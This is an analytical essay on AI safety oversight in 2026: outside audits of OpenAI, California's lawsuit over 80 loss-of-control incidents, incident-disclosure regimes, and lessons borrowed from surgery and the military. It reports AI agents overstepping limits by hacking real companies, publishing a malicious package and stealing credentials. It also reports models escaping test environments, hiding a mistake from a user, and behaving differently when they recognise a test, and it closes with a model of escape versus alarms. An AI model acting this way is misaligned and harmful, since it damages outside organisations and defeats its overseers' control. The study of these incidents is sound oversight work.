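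Some of the terms protect the assessors' independence. Transluce is taking no payment, controls the text of its report and will give an unredacted version to OpenAI's board committee that oversees safety. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions.

Other terms could keep important findings from the public. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that colleagues had ignored genuine alerts for a week, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo would have to find proof in the logs or report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the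 July and September escapes both involved such models.

### The dispute over access

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

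In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had agreed to and had narrowed the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said this was only the initial access and Meinke had misrepresented it. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot yet tell who is right.

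One of the claims Apollo has agreed to assess is that no model has tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use. Records from part of one training run cannot establish that. Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

METR and Redwood Research have shown that limited access can be enough to find a flaw, but assessors need much wider access to support a claim that something never happened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) ranks outside checks on a four-level scale, from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The paper does not rate these pilots, but their fixed terms and selected material put them nearer the bottom of the scale.

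Time also limits what outside investigators can check. METR and Redwood had six days on site to investigate the July break-in, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, concludes that the study was incomplete. With four months, Apollo's staff should be able to check more of the evidence themselves, provided OpenAI gives it to them.

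### California's 80 incidents

On the day OpenAI announced the assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that it developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its controls, created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose financial penalties. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested these allegations.

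Bonta's best-known claim is that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office. If so, the figure is more credible than an opponent's accusation alone, but the public has only the state's account of the admission. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the figure is higher than the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

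OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. In the statement as the press reported it, he did not dispute the figure of 80. Other companies have disclosed similar incidents, but that does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

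The total is also of little use in judging whether the new procedures work, because the published accounts do not give dates for the 80 incidents. If nearly all of them happened before August, they help to explain why OpenAI needed new rules, but if 30 happened afterwards, the rules are working badly. It is unclear, too, what counts as losing control. The term might cover both an agent that opened one forbidden web page and hundreds of agents that attacked a company for two days.

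A dated list of incidents, with the severity of each and the number of tests and training runs each month, would help show whether the procedures work. As with civilian casualties, analysts would have to allow for the fact that looking harder turns up more incidents. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 incidents, and the complaint describes the company's responses to subpoenas as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

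## Can lessons pass between AI companies, and from armies and hospitals to AI?

In the summer of 2026 four AI developers learned that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. At Anthropic, Meta and Google, the models used an internet connection that should not have been there. Those three companies had all hired Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests how well AI models can hack.

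### One open connection, three developers

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Irregular was running "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden information. The prompt wrongly told Claude that it was offline.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, it found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. This happened in four runs, and in each one the model identified the system as real and continued.

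In another case, a newer model called Mythos 5 found instructions for a fictional company's programmers to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner, from which the model stole credentials. Early on, Mythos 5 had considered that it might be on the real internet and that publishing the package would then be wrong. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks were set to 2026.

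A third model, built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

Google's Gemini also encountered a fictional company with a real company's name, possibly in the same exercise, and guessed a password to get in. In two other cases it used login details found in public repositories. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real, and that Irregular confirmed the cause was the same as at the other developers. Less is known about Meta's model, Muse Spark, which exploited a vulnerability in another company's system and reportedly made changes there. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Irregular called this the "exact same" problem as Anthropic's.

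### Could anyone have learned in time?

| Developer | Incident | Developer found out | Developer's public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September |
| Meta | Not stated | Late July | 5 August |
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | July | July | 21 July |

Anthropic's first incident came before Google's, but a stricter reporting law would not have helped Google. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection until July, so they had no lesson to share. If someone had read the April transcripts within a few days, Irregular could have closed the connection before it tested Gemini in May.

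Once OpenAI published its account, the lesson spread quickly. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and it found all three incidents within a day. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified every affected developer by the end of the month. Google therefore learned about its May break-ins within about ten days of OpenAI's announcement. The shared contractor had spread the fault to three developers, but it also helped the warning reach them quickly.

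Google then said nothing publicly for about seven weeks, until the Wall Street Journal found out. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the incident publicly because its model had done no damage. Google did tell the three companies, and a spokesperson said it had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The silence probably put few people at risk, because Anthropic had already described the fault and Irregular had fixed it.

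Even so, damage is a poor test of whether an incident is worth reporting. The same connection let Gemini guess a password and Opus 4.7 copy a company's data, so a developer that reported only the second incident would leave out half the evidence about the fault. Researchers also need reports of cases in which a model stopped, to learn why some models stop and others carry on.

OpenAI was slow to report one of its smaller incidents. In October 2025 one of its models uploaded a file to a public hosting service so it could cite the file as a source. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May 2026, according to the list in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and published it on 16 September. Under the company's current targets, a simple case like this would become public in the first half of June, counting from discovery. That would have given other developers several more months to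 check what their own agents could send out.

### Who hears about an incident

The table compares the main channels. The deadlines in California and Europe start when a developer discovers or becomes aware of an incident, so they would not have started until July for the April break-in.

| Channel | What it covers | Who receives it | How fast | Do other developers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's disclosure framework | Misaligned behaviour, even without harm | The public | 6 or 12 business days; longer for complex cases | Yes |
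| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Only as anonymised yearly figures |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | The state | 72 hours | Not directly |
| EU code of practice | Serious security breaches and serious harm | EU AI Office and national authorities | 5 days for breaches, 15 for several kinds of harm | No |
| OECD incident monitor | Events that its system labels as AI incidents or hazards | The public | No deadline | Yes, in summary |

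OpenAI announced its disclosure framework in September, together with six incidents. Any employee can flag a case. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties generally go on a slower track. The targets are therefore looser for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, which outsiders most need to hear about, than for behaviour inside the company. Employees who want a case disclosed can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled, but the framework is voluntary and those leaders can still refuse.

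OpenAI's framework does cover incidents that the laws miss. The company's agents had written roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki, and it had treated this as a research finding instead of a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki incident fits neither of the EU code's categories cleanly, because there was no obvious breach or serious harm. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that an incident need not cause harm to qualify under OpenAI's framework.

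California's law does much less to spread lessons between companies. A developer must report the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law's text, as published by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from public records requests. The state will instead publish yearly totals without company names, which would not have helped an engineer at Google find the open connection. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first yearly report as due on 1 January 2027.

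It is also unclear how many of the 2026 break-ins California's law covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The law defines reportable incidents separately, but legislators mainly had in mind far greater harm than a model copying a few hundred rows of data. In August, OpenAI asked California to also require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

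The RAISE Act's deadline is shorter than California's, but the act does not take effect until 2027.

Anyone can read public incident databases, but they are more useful for counting incidents than for preventing them, because they usually contain little that an engineer can use. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has a short AI-generated summary. It mentions misconfigured test environments, but not that the prompt wrongly described the model as offline or that a fictional target had a real company's name.

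Full transcripts would be much more useful. Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted record of the run in which Claude built the malicious package. Another developer could replay that record to test its own monitors, which its engineers would not have designed around the incident.

### Secrecy, lawsuits and competition law

Companies have some good reasons to withhold details. Anthropic said it could not yet release more transcripts because it had to protect the organisations its models had broken into. A full description of an unfixed flaw would also help attackers. Other secrecy mainly protects the company. CalMatters (2025) reports that even the incident reports California shares with legislators and the governor may be redacted to hide what companies call trade secrets.

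Fear of lawsuits is another obstacle to sharing lessons. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and published an account of what went wrong. In November California sued, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's choice to test dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A lawyer at another company might conclude that publishing less is safer. Anthropic says it approaches its fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a good attitude for engineers but could sound like an admission in court.

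The lawsuit also gives companies a reason to be open, because part of California's complaint is that OpenAI misled the public. A company that hides an incident may be worse off if the state finds out later. American aviation handles part of this problem with a reporting system run by NASA, which removes names from reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can avoid some penalties, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could protect an engineer who reports an open connection without protecting a company that ignored it.

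Contractors would need protection too. Irregular was the only organisation working with all three developers, but LawAI says SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for reporting a problem. A small firm may hesitate to report a developer that provides much of its income.

Competition law is a smaller obstacle to AI companies sharing information about incidents than to their agreeing to slow development. Four paying subscribers have brought a class action accusing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, according to a brief notice by Enterprise DNA. Courts are suspicious when competitors agree to produce less. A warning that a test environment has an open connection doesn't limit what anyone produces, so companies should be able to share it with little legal risk, provided they don't discuss release dates in the same meeting.

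### Proposals for common standards

Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic separately called for tighter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on the pace of frontier development. A few hours later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common safety standards that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold.

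OpenAI argues that common standards would let companies take precautions without losing ground to less careful competitors. It says its own pause in training and testing was costly, and that it paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. This argument is sound only if everyone can tell when a model has reached a threshold. Infocom, a Greek technology site drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

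If a model gives the correct next pieces of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

> perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A lower perplexity means better prediction. Suppose one company's model reads whole words and gives each correct word a probability of 1/16. Its perplexity is 16. Another company's model splits every word into two pieces and gives each correct piece a probability of 1/4. The whole word still gets a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the model's perplexity is 4. The two models predict the text equally well, but a regulator who compared the published figures would think the second was far ahead.

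Companies could make their perplexity scores comparable by agreeing on the same text and unit. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI would combine the measure with other tests, but outsiders cannot verify its published figures, and its proposal does not settle how to enforce the limits.

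The state legislators who wrote the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois had made a related proposal in September. They called on developers to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). All of these plans require competitors or governments to agree on how fast AI should advance. Developers could far more easily agree to send one another a short incident report within a few days, and that would have been enough to warn the others about the open connection. OpenAI says it wants to develop shared disclosure criteria with other companies and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

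### How far AI development resembles surgery and war

The surgical checklist and AMISOM's policy on indirect fire suggest that procedures transfer best when the new organisation faces the same failure and has the means to follow the rule. Anyone borrowing a procedure for AI therefore has to ask how similar AI development is to the work the procedure was written for.

Surgeons repeat the same steps many times a day, so they can practise a rule and measure its effect. AI testing is at least as repetitive. Anthropic found six runs with unauthorised access among the 141,006 it searched, or about one in 23,500. That gives it a baseline, but changes in such a low rate are hard to detect. Even if nothing changed, there would be about a 96 per cent chance of seeing no incident in the next 1,000 runs. Anthropic would need about 70,000 runs without an incident to show with 95 per cent confidence that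 the rate had fallen. These estimates treat runs as independent, although four of the six incidents came from the same exercise. Frontier training runs are too rare for developers to learn about them in this way.

The causes of failure in surgery are fairly stable. A sponge left inside a patient, for example, will be as dangerous next year as it is now. Organisational causes of failure in AI are stable too, since an open connection remains a danger whichever model uses it. But the models change, and the three Anthropic models behaved differently in the same kind of exercise. Only the newest stopped on its own, though Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

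Harm from AI agents is in some respects easier to measure than harm from an airstrike. A developer can keep a complete record of what an agent did, whereas an air force often cannot see inside the building it has bombed. But someone has to read the record, and the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Some harm is hard to count, such as a model leaving itself instructions to hide a mistake from a user. OpenAI said its six published cases did not show how common such behaviour was.

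AI developers can stop more easily than soldiers can, because a company that halts a test usually loses time and money, while a platoon that holds its fire may lose someone. Commercial pressure to keep going is strong, but it is a weaker excuse than enemy fire. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. But the authority to stop is not enough if the switch doesn't work, as OpenAI's failed shutdown in September shows.

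AI falls furthest short of the best of the other fields in independent investigation. In Ontario, outside researchers could publish a disappointing result about the surgical checklist. AI developers mostly investigate themselves or choose their investigators. Anthropic discussed a review by METR with access to all the transcripts, and Illinois has passed a law requiring outside safety auditors, but AI has no established equivalent of the boards that investigate air crashes. California's attorney general can demand documents, but he is trying to win a lawsuit and will not necessarily look for the explanation most useful to other engineers.

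### Why borrow from armies and hospitals at all?

Many failures in these fields come from how people organise work, and they recur in very different settings. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on how to run the tests and had different expectations about internet access. People relied on a check that nobody was carrying out, as reportedly happened with Maven before the Minab strike. The remedy in both cases is that work cannot start until one named person has confirmed the fact in question.

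Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. That is a good reason for AI developers to borrow first from ordinary computer security, whose methods are closer to the problem than those of armies or hospitals. But the developers already had access to those methods and employed people who knew them. Armies and hospitals can teach them how an organisation comes to neglect a precaution that everyone agrees on, and how to check that people have really adopted it. Without such checks, a developer's staff may tick a box confirming that the internet is off without looking, as some of Ontario's surgical teams may have done with their checklist.

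### What borrowed rules cannot cover

AI models change quickly, so some rules soon go out of date. A rule that relies on a model stopping when it notices that a target is real may not hold for the next release. Rules about the model's surroundings last longer. Developers should therefore make checks on connections and contractors permanent, and retest any finding about a model's behaviour when they replace the model.

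AI models may also behave well in a test because they recognise it, a problem surgeons do not face with anaesthetised patients. In the PyPI case, by contrast, a model did harm because it wrongly thought it was in a test. Developers can monitor agents during ordinary work as well as in tests, and build containment that holds whatever the model believes. Even with both measures, developers would not know how a model would behave if it were confident that nobody was watching.

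The most serious objection is that an agent may find a way out that no earlier incident has revealed, as OpenAI's models did in July. Other models used an internal software repository as a message board to pass answers between training tasks that were supposed to be separate. It is hard to see how a list of past incidents could have included either route.

A borrowed rule gives less protection against an opponent that searches for gaps than against accidental errors. If surgeons make ten kinds of error equally often and a checklist prevents nine of them, injuries should fall by about 90 per cent. But if a test environment has ten possible ways out and reports from other companies have helped a developer close nine, an agent that tries all ten will still escape. War is closer to AI than surgery is, because an enemy also looks for gaps in the rules, as insurgents did when they sheltered among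 civilians.

Closing nine of the ten routes still helps if failed attempts can set off an alarm. Suppose each attempt, successful or not, has a 20 per cent chance of alerting staff, and the agent tries the routes in random order. With all ten open, it escapes on its first attempt and goes unnoticed 80 per cent of the time. With only one open, it usually has to try several closed routes first, and its chance of escaping unnoticed falls to about 36 per cent. That chance would be higher if the agent could tell which attempts trigger the alarm. Closing the routes also provides this benefit only if someone is ready to act when the alarm sounds.
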